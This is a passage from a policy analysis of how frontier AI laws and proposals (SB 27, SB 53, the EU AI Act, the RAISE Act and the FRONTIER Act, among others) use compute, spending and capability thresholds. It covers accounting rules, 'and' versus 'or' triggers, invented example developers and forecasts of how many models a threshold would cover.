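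The twelve-month period suits a fast-growing industry better than SB 53's calendar year. A new laboratory that started spending $200 million a month in February would pass $1 billion in the summer, but a test based on the previous calendar year would not apply to it until January. Even the twelve-month test counts only past spending, so the laboratory would have several months of large-scale research before the rules applied. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample definition avoids this by including planned spending.

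From April 2027, SB 27 would limit the share of computing power that such a developer could use for frontier AI research, including training, experiments and running AI agents. It would also bar the developer from using a model to automate frontier research until a waiting period has passed since the last change to the model's weights. During the wait, the developer could still train and test the model, serve it to customers or use it for safety work. The bill doesn't yet specify the maximum share or the length of the wait. According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), developers would also have to publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power between research, risk mitigation and customers.

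These duties are much more intrusive than publishing a safety plan, which is a good reason for a higher money test than AB 1's. Misclassifying a company would directly slow its research. The bill uses money only to determine which companies it covers. It uses compute for more purposes than earlier laws did, to determine which models it covers and how much research a company may do.

### What the AI Futures Project would change

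Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, support SB 27 and advised one of its sponsors, the Secure AI Project, so their criticisms are meant to make the bill stricter. Their main concern about its definitions is that the cap and waiting period cover only models trained with more than 10^25 operations. A developer could avoid both by doing its automated research with smaller models.

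Critics think algorithms are probably improving so fast that a new model trained with just under 10^25 operations could outperform the older, larger models allowed after a wait of several months. This requires much faster progress than earlier research found. That research found a doubling every nine months, so six months of progress is equivalent to only 1.6 times as much compute, and it would take about two and a half years before a new model at 10^25 could match an old one at 10^26. The criticism is stronger if AI has since sped up the research, or if a developer can distil its newest large model into a small one. SB 27 would forbid using the output of a model still in its waiting period to materially improve frontier training processes, but a court might have to decide whether that includes distillation.

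The exemption for smaller models also affects the money test. According to Lifland and colleagues, the $1 billion includes only spending on research on models above 10^25 operations. A developer could spend $3 billion a year on research and stay outside the law if it could attribute all but $900 million to smaller models. At the October 2026 transaction price for H100s, $1 billion would pay for about 50 training runs just below 10^25 operations. The exemption therefore weakens the main advantage of measuring spending across a whole company. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising it.

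They object to the counting rules for the cap on research computing. SB 27 counts operations but lets each developer choose how to measure them, so a developer can pick the method and assign chips to jobs in whatever way gives the lowest share for research. Companies with several kinds of chip have more ways to do this, which is unfair to those with only one.

Research's share of a company's compute could depend heavily on how operations are counted. Suppose a company has identical chips and uses half of them for research in 16-bit format and half to serve customers in 8-bit format, in which the chips can work twice as fast. If the company counts each chip's peak speed in the format it uses, research accounts for a third of the operations. If it counts the operations the chips actually perform, and the research chips reach 40% of peak speed while those serving customers reach only 10% because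 they often wait for data, research accounts for two thirds. Under a law capping research at 50% of operations, the company would comply by the first method and violate the cap by the second.

Such choices would be difficult to challenge at first. Lifland and colleagues note that independent verification of developers' reports would begin only in October 2028, eighteen months after the cap, and that the regulator could not conduct audits before then. Only the Attorney General could seek fines, which could reach $1 million or an unspecified percentage of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater, for each day of each violation.

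A size test meant to protect start-ups leaves another gap. Those start-ups could use a leading developer's newest model for AI research immediately, and the computing would not count towards that developer's cap. Lifland and colleagues worry that the results would get back to the large developer. Closing this gap would mean regulating some companies well below $1 billion or restricting what the largest developers may sell to them.

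### Capital and staff

A proposed California ballot measure listed research spending, capital raised and number of staff alongside compute. Companies raise capital before they spend it, so a regulator could identify a new laboratory earlier by capital raised than by spending, when it had several billion dollars but had not yet trained anything large. But Google funds its research from its other business, and DeepSeek is backed by a hedge fund, so neither needs to raise outside capital for AI. Staff numbers would also miss DeepSeek, for the reason California's working group gave when it advised against headcount thresholds.

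The table lists the tests in each law and proposal with a numerical threshold. Where an amendment replaced a test, both versions appear.

| Law or proposal | Compute test | Money or size test | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations, which the provider can contest | None; cost, time and energy can help indicate compute | In force |
| California SB 1047 | More than 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million at average cloud prices | Vetoed in 2024 |
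| SB 1047, for fine-tuning a covered model | At least 3 × 10^25 | Fine-tuning cost above $10 million at average cloud prices | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties | In force |
| New York RAISE Act, original version | More than 10^26, or distilled from such a model | Compute cost above $100 million, or $5 million for distillation; developer's total above $100 million | Replaced in March 2026 |
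| New York RAISE Act, amended | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million, for large developers | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million, for large developers | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Great American AI Act | More than about 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act | More than 10^26, adjustable by rule | Two higher tiers based on the developer's size | Introduced in July 2026, revision outlined in November |
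| Anthropic's framework | More than 10^25 | AI revenue above $500 million or AI research spending above $1 billion | Company proposal |
| California AB 1 | More than 10^25 | Frontier research spending above $100 million a year, for the strongest duties | Introduced in December 2026 |
| California SB 27 | More than 10^25 | Frontier research spending above $1 billion in twelve months, counting compute and staff | Introduced in December 2026 |

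## How the measures could be counted and combined

The effect of a threshold of 10^26 operations depends on which operations the law counts. OpenAI's final training runs used about a tenth of its research compute in 2024, so counting all of that compute could give a total ten times as high as counting only the final runs. The European and American thresholds also differ by a factor of ten.

### Seven principles for counting

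In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier propose seven principles meant to leave developers few ways to shrink their totals on paper:

1. Count all the technical costs and compute that the developer uses on the way to the final system.
2. Leave out the costs and compute behind open resources that already exist.
3. Leave out work that only reduces risks to society.
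4. Accept reasonable estimates where exact figures aren't available.
5. Require an itemised report that an auditor can check.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which can trigger the rules.
7. Update the thresholds and the counting rules regularly.

The itemised report would list each activity in preparing data, training, fine-tuning and testing. For each one, the developer would describe its purpose, show the calculation, and justify any estimate or exemption. Casper and colleagues compare this to the financial records that companies already send to governments. They acknowledge that the report would add to developers' paperwork and that sharing sensitive details with a regulator creates a security risk.

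Their cost total is narrower than research spending in California's SB 27, because it leaves out staff, operations and the purchase of hardware. Leaving out staff makes the total depend on who does the work. A developer that buys 100,000 worked mathematics solutions from a contractor has to count the price, but a literal reading of the definition leaves out the cost if the developer's own salaried mathematicians write them.

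### The dispute over what to leave out

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, published narrower guidance for counting compute. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* recommends treating all operations equally whatever their precision, and ignoring details that together change the total by less than 5%. The larger disagreements with Casper and colleagues concern whole activities:

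| Activity | Casper and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating calculations to save memory | Count | Leave out |
| Versions and branches that the developer discards | Count | Leave out |
| Training a teacher model separately | Count | Leave out |
| Work that only reduces risks | Leave out, with a justification | No general exemption, but a separate safety filter is not part of the model |

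Repeated calculations matter least. The backward pass of training needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and a developer short of memory can discard them and recalculate them later. Repeating the whole forward pass adds two operations per parameter per token to the usual six, an increase of a third. The Forum is right that this doesn't make the model more capable. But a regulator who works from chip-hours can't separate the repeated operations from the rest, and counting them affects only models already close to the threshold.

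Counting discarded versions can change the total much more. The Forum would exclude them because the final model doesn't explicitly include information from them. That reason is weak, since developers learn from failed versions what to avoid. Under Cottier and colleagues' range of 1.2 to 4 times the final run, a final run of 6 × 10^25 operations would mean total development compute of 7.2 × 10^25 to 2.4 × 10^26. Deciding which experiments belong to which model is difficult in practice. Casper and colleagues admit that some basic research will remain hard to classify, and they rely on the itemised reports to alert the regulator to such cases.

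The largest gap comes from teacher models, which help to train other models. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted cost excludes the R1 model that helped to train it. They say accounting rules may be of little use unless the rules close this loophole. They credited the European Commission's draft guidelines with counting teacher models, but the final version leaves out a teacher's training.

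The principles proposed by Casper and colleagues close only part of the loophole. A developer counts what it incurs through its own activities, purchases and formal partnerships. If it buys answers from a competitor's model, it would count the price and an estimate of the compute used to produce them, but apparently not the compute the competitor used to train that model. If the model that supplies the answers is open, its training adds nothing to the count. Casper and colleagues defend the exemption for open resources by arguing that records of their origins are often poor and that everyone can use them anyway. They suggest one exception, for anything the developer itself released openly in roughly the six months before it started on the new model, because otherwise a company could publish a half-finished model, download it and start counting from zero.

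Casper and colleagues would exempt safety work such as filtering images of child abuse from training data, teaching a model to refuse criminal requests, or testing it for national security risks. The developer would have to show that the work didn't also make the model more capable. This will be hard to show for much fine-tuning, which often makes a model both more useful and better behaved. The exemption is unlikely to matter much for compute, since refusal training and tests normally use a small part of the total. It matters more under a broad spending test that includes safety researchers' salaries.

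Erben and colleagues take an intermediate position in their study for the EU. They would count by default all computation that directly contributes to changing a released model's parameters, with specific exclusions. They warn that any fixed definition encourages developers to design training methods that comply with its wording but not its purpose.

A broad count is harder to avoid than a narrow one but also harder to apply. The two may cover a similar set of developers if the broad count has a higher threshold, so a legislature that adopts the Forum's narrower definitions should choose a lower threshold than one that adopts Casper and colleagues' broader principles.

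The Forum's guidance also affects which models a regulator hears about. If several variants of one base model exceed the threshold, the developer would report only the best one every six months. This avoids a lot of repetitive testing, but the developer may decide what "best" means. A variant with weaker safeguards could be more dangerous even if it scores slightly lower on benchmarks.

### Why cost and compute need separate triggers

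Cost and compute usually rise together, but a developer can sometimes trade one for the other. For example, it can pay people to write data, which is expensive but takes no computation, instead of generating the data cheaply with a model, which takes a lot. Casper and colleagues argue that a developer facing only one threshold could choose its data to stay below it.

Suppose a developer plans a training run of 8 × 10^25 operations, which would cost about $154 million on H100s at the October 2026 transaction price. It also needs a large set of worked solutions to difficult problems, and can have a model generate them or pay experts to write them:

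| Source of the solutions | Total compute | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| A model, using 2.5 × 10^25 operations | 1.05 × 10^26 | $202 million |
| Human experts, for $100 million | 8 × 10^25 | $254 million |

A compute threshold of 10^26 would cover the developer only if it used a model to generate the solutions, and a cost threshold of $225 million would cover it only if it hired experts. A rule that applies when a developer crosses either threshold would cover it in both cases.

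Separate thresholds also provide a check against mistakes and fraud. A developer that buys answers from another company's model may not know how much compute it took to produce them, but it has an invoice showing what it paid. Conversely, the price a developer paid for its chips doesn't affect a count of operations.

### "And", "or" and staged rules

If a law joins two thresholds with "and", it covers only developers that exceed both, so a developer can avoid coverage by staying below either one. If the law joins them with "or", a developer must stay below both to avoid coverage.

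Suppose a regulator ought to supervise 100 developers. A compute threshold misses 20 of them, and a spending threshold misses 10. An "and" rule covers only developers that exceed both thresholds, so it misses everyone that either threshold misses, which is between 20 and 30 developers. An "or" rule covers developers that exceed either threshold, so it misses only those that both thresholds miss, which is between none and 10. However, an "or" rule also burdens every harmless company that exceeds either threshold, while an "and" rule burdens only those that exceed both.

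Combining two measures helps less when they fail in the same cases. If all 10 developers missed by the spending threshold are also below the compute threshold, an "or" rule, which covers developers above either threshold, still misses all 10. The cost of a training run will often fail where compute fails, so a company's yearly research spending is a better measure to combine with compute.

Recent American bills mostly use "and" rules for their heavier duties. According to PolicyRisk's summary, H.R. 9925, a bill in Congress, defines a "large frontier developer" as a company that has a model trained with more than 10^26 operations and that, in the previous 36 months, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Over three years, that spending averages $333 million a year, well below SB 27's $1 billion. But each added condition gives companies another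 way to avoid the duties, and a developer with no revenue would fall outside this category however much it spent.

The earlier Great American AI Act had a wider gap of this kind, because a laboratory with plenty of capital and no revenue would have had no duties. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that the FRONTIER Act corrected this by applying its basic duties from the day a developer crosses the compute threshold, with no minimum revenue. The bill also added a test of AI development spending that deliberately ignores how a company accounts for it, which avoids disputes over how to spread the cost of a cluster over several years.

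A staged rule uses a measure that is easy to collect to decide who must provide one that is harder to collect. Cloud companies could supply the first measure. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) points out that a customer's total compute use is an upper limit on the size of any single training run, even if the cloud company doesn't know what the customer was doing. It says that only a few of any provider's customers are likely to have access to enough compute to train a frontier model.

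For example, a customer that rents 5,000 H100s for 90 days uses 10.8 million chip-hours. Even at the chips' full 8-bit speed, which no real training run reaches, that is 7.7 × 10^25 operations. A regulator using a 10^26 threshold could conclude that this customer had not crossed it without asking what it trained, provided the customer had no other computers. With a 10^25 threshold, the customer would have to supply a count of the operations it used. Customers that split their work among several cloud companies would escape this check unless someone added up the totals, and companies with their own data centres would need to report directly.

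Only companies that cross the first threshold reach the second stage, so a staged rule works like an "and" rule for the heavier duties. But the regulator can set the first threshold low, because a company that crosses it only has to fill in a form. The Frontier Model Forum suggests a similar approach within a single company, which could start with a rough estimate from chip-days and make a precise calculation only if the model looks close to the threshold.

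### Five rules applied to five invented developers

The companies and figures in the following example are invented, but each company resembles a type of developer that has caused difficulties for existing laws.

| Developer | Largest training run (operations) | Yearly AI research spending | Computing capacity it owns or rents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient leading laboratory | 6 × 10^25 | $6 billion | 800 MW |
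| Well-funded laboratory without revenue | 1.2 × 10^26 | $900 million | 60 MW |
| Start-up adapting an open model | 10^23, on top of a model trained with 5 × 10^25 | $15 million | 1 MW |
| Large firm with modest models | 4 × 10^24 | $1.5 billion | 300 MW |
| Firm that relies on distillation | 8 × 10^24, using a competitor's model trained with 3 × 10^26 | $80 million | 5 MW |

Suppose the leading laboratory, the laboratory without revenue and the distilling firm all have models capable enough to need supervision. The start-up sells a customer service tool, and the large firm's models are well behind the frontier.

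Four of the rules use compute and money. The $100 million test measures the cost of the largest training run at market prices, and the $1 billion tests measure yearly research spending. The fifth rule requires any company with at least 50 MW of AI computing capacity to declare what it uses that capacity for. All five count only the developer's own final run.

| Developer | 10^26 alone | 10^26 and $100 million | 10^25 and $1 billion a year | 10^25 or $1 billion a year | 50 MW reporting duty |
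|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient leading laboratory | Missed | Missed | Covered | Covered | Must report |
| Laboratory without revenue | Covered | Covered | Missed | Covered | Must report |
| Start-up | Spared | Spared | Spared | Spared | Spared |
| Large firm with modest models | Spared | Spared | Spared | Covered needlessly | Must report |
| Distilling firm | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

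The threshold of 10^26 operations alone covers one of the three developers that need supervision, and the rule of 10^25 operations and $1 billion covers another. A law could combine the two by applying to any developer that exceeds 10^26 operations, or that exceeds 10^25 and spends more than $1 billion. That would cover both laboratories but not the large firm. The "or" rule covers the same two laboratories and the large firm as well.

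Adding a $100 million cost requirement to the 10^26 compute threshold doesn't change the result here, but it makes the result less stable. If the laboratory without revenue trained its model on H100s in 8-bit format, the run would cost about $115 million at the October 2026 rental price. If that price fell by 14%, the run would cost less than $100 million and the law would no longer cover it.

The power-based duty covers the two laboratories and the large firm but doesn't distinguish between them, because capacity shows only how much computing is possible. It is useful as a first stage, after which the regulator could ask the three companies for their training compute and spending. Even then, a developer could train a model with 10^26 operations in 100 days on about 15 MW of the newest chips without having to report.

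None of the rules covers the distilling firm. A rule that added the teacher's compute would put the firm at more than 3 × 10^26 operations, but the firm probably doesn't know the teacher's compute, since its competitor keeps it secret. Adding the compute of any model that a developer builds on would also put the start-up, which makes a customer service tool, above 10^25 operations, so the "or" rule would cover it.

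Counting the compute used in experiments would also change the table. Multiplying the leading laboratory's 6 × 10^25 operations by 2.2, Cottier and colleagues' median factor, gives 1.3 × 10^26, so the 10^26 threshold alone would be enough to cover the laboratory.

These results depend on the invented figures. If the laboratory without revenue spent $1.1 billion instead of $900 million, the rule of 10^25 and $1 billion would cover both laboratories and would be the best of the five.

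### How many models a fixed threshold covers

The number of models above a threshold determines how many staff a regulator needs. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, by Kumar and Manning, forecasts that 81 models will exceed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028. They made the forecast in April 2025 in three steps.

Kumar and Manning first projected the total computing used for AI, with a median growth rate of 4.1-fold a year. This rate is a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold, and they describe the weighting as subjective. They then assumed that developers would use 40% of the total to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They divided this training compute among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023, and repeated the calculation 1,000 times with different assumptions.

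The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% ranges in brackets. The first three columns of figures count all models released by the end of each year. The last column counts only that year's new models that used at least a tenth as much compute as the largest model to date.

| Year | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^27 | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
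| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) | 15 (7–35) |

The ranges are wide enough that a regulator using the 10^26 threshold might have anywhere from 45 to 148 models to supervise by the end of 2028. Kumar and Manning tested the method on 2020 to 2023, and the actual counts all fell within its 90% ranges. But they had fitted the method to data that included those years, so the test shows only that it can reproduce past counts. The database also leaves out some less prominent models, so the medians are more likely to be too low than too high.

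The forecast doesn't give the number of models a particular law would cover. It includes models sold only in China, which European and American rules might not cover, and image and video generators, which may not count as general-purpose models. It leaves out versions that other companies modify, some of which might need separate supervision.

### What happened by late 2026

In April 2025, about 30 public models had been trained with more than 10^25 operations, two of them with more than 10^26. The median forecast for the end of 2026 is 77 models above 10^25 and 24 above 10^26. Nobody appears to have published a comparable count for 2026, so only parts of the forecast can be checked.

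Sam McCandlish's disclosure about Anthropic suggests that the second figure may be too high. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that some of the company's 2026 models were well below 10^26 FLOPs. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that McCandlish later confirmed that the figures include reinforcement learning and other post-training, which makes it less likely that the models are under 10^26 only because Anthropic used a narrow count. A commenter on the post guessed that the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, are still above 10^26.

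The forecast for 10^27 is harder to judge. The largest run with a public estimate is still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26, so the count based on public estimates is zero, which is within the forecast range of zero to five. David Sacks's claim that leading models use about 10^27 also fits that range if he meant only a few of them. Poleg, in *Frontier training compute*, a chart of the largest known runs up to August 2026, cautions that estimates for recent and undisclosed models may change.

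One of the forecast's assumptions also looks doubtful. By Epoch AI's estimates, final training runs for released models took about $0.5 billion of the $7 billion that OpenAI spent on compute in 2024, or 7%, far below the 40% that the forecast assumes. If experiments and serving customers are taking a growing share of compute, developers will release fewer very large models than forecast. If the share for final runs has always been low, the gap might not matter much, because the forecast starts from the models that developers released.

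If Anthropic's models are between 10^25 and 10^26, the forecast for 10^25 stays the same and only the count above 10^26 changes. Based on the 2026 medians, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would roughly triple the number of models covered, from 24 to 77. That supports Sacks's complaint about the number of companies affected, but the range he wants to leave out probably contains some of the models most worth testing.

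In 2025, Erben and colleagues had recommended the opposite change. They advised the EU to aim for the 10 to 20 most advanced models and to raise its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, because the lower threshold would cover too many models from earlier generations. The forecast of 24 models is close to their target, but a threshold of 10^26 would leave out most of the Claude models released in 2026.

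### A threshold that moves with the largest run

Setting the threshold relative to the largest model keeps the number of models counted each year from growing much. In the forecast, about 15 new models a year come within a factor of ten of the largest model's training compute, with little change from 2025 to 2028. With a fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the median forecasts imply 17 new models in 2026 and 34 in 2028.

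The forecast number of models within a factor of ten of the largest is steady because of how developers have divided their compute. In the data for 2017 to 2023, models of one size together used about ten times as much compute as models a tenth of that size. Each larger model used about ten times as much compute as each smaller one, so there were roughly as many large models as small ones. Any tenfold range below the largest model therefore contains a similar number of models, however large that model is. The actual number was less steady than the forecast, varying between 7 and 19 from 2020 to 2023.

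Kumar and Manning describe how such a rule could work. A regulator would find the largest model at the start of a three-month period, and the rule would apply to any model trained during that period with at least a tenth as much compute. Developers would then know the threshold in advance.

But setting a relative threshold requires knowing the size of the largest run, which leading developers keep secret. The threshold would now be 5 × 10^25 operations if the largest run is Grok 4's, or 10^26 if Sacks is right. The invented laboratory with a run of 6 × 10^25 would be covered in the first case but not the second. A regulator could require confidential reports, but it would probably need a fixed threshold to decide who had to send them.

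A single wasteful project could also raise the threshold for everyone. If one company trained a poor model with 5 × 10^27 operations, every model trained with fewer than 5 × 10^26 would fall below the threshold, including better ones. Erben and colleagues suggest using the overall growth trend instead of the single largest run, which would reduce this risk. But an efficient developer that stays at the frontier while its competitors' runs grow would still fall further below the threshold each year.

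### When and how to update

Better algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold over time. Erben and colleagues also give two reasons to raise it. Society may learn to defend itself against abilities that were once dangerous, and a regulator can assess only a limited number of models.

They recommend a review twice a year of the number of models above the threshold, the abilities of recent models and the evidence on algorithms. Casper and colleagues suggest reviews every three or six months. Such short intervals are reasonable if the aim is to follow the frontier, because training compute grows fourfold a year. At that rate, a threshold set correctly in January is off by a factor of two in July and four the next January. California's process would be slower, since its legislature receives recommendations once a year and then has to pass a bill.

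Evidence on algorithms is the hardest to get. The best method is to train models with and without an improvement and compare them, which is extremely expensive at frontier scale. Erben and colleagues ask whether regulators could have their own budget for such experiments. Companies already have much of this information, and McCandlish's disclosure shows how much a single voluntary statement can change what outsiders understand.

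### Capability tests as a second stage

Many proposals use compute to decide which models to test and the test results to decide what happens next. The Frontier Model Forum accepts compute as one of several triggers for testing capabilities directly, and would prefer thresholds based on capability once they are ready. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 proposal by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would require developers above a compute threshold to submit their models to a Department of Energy testing programme before selling them.

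The two stages fit the order in which information becomes available. Erben and colleagues suggest that a developer notify the regulator three to four weeks before training begins, once it has decided how much compute to use. The developer would send details after training and again when the model was finished. The regulator could use the time in between to prepare its tests.

According to Lifland and colleagues, SB 27 would require reports that cover test results, the models' capabilities and surveys of employees, including questions about how much AI speeds up their work. IT之家 reports that McCandlish has likewise argued that regulators should consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research, as well as the size of training runs.

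Some proposals would base the threshold itself on capability. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a paper from the AI developer Cohere, suggests covering models that score in the top percentiles on a regularly updated set of benchmarks, with separate rankings for different kinds of model. Such a threshold would rise automatically as models improved. But a percentile depends on which models are in the ranking. Adding 50 weak models to a ranking of 100 would expand the top 10% from 10 models to 15 without any change at the frontier.

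Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act also defines a frontier model by capability instead of a fixed amount of compute, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. The government would get access to such models for testing but couldn't block their release. A capability-based definition could cover an efficient or distilled model. However, regulators can't test every new model, so they would still need a measure such as compute or spending to decide which to test first.

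Pre-training loss, a model's prediction error before any reinforcement learning, could measure capability earlier than benchmarks do. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that companies adopt common limits based partly on loss. They would not exceed each limit until they could better understand and monitor their models. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training.

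Loss has an advantage over a count of operations. A more efficient training run reaches a lower loss with the same compute, so loss would reflect some of the improvements that keep Anthropic's models under 10^26 operations. But it leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning, and companies would have to measure it on the same text for their results to be comparable.

A second stage cannot find dangerous models that the first stage missed. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* suggests combining compute with benchmarks and expert testing, and considering rules for whole organisations or particular uses of AI. Erben and colleagues propose investigating any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute. They meant this to catch false reports, but it would now also flag honest developers with efficient methods. That may be just as useful,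 since a regulator needs to know about both. The check could also find the distilling firm in the example, but only after the firm had released its model.
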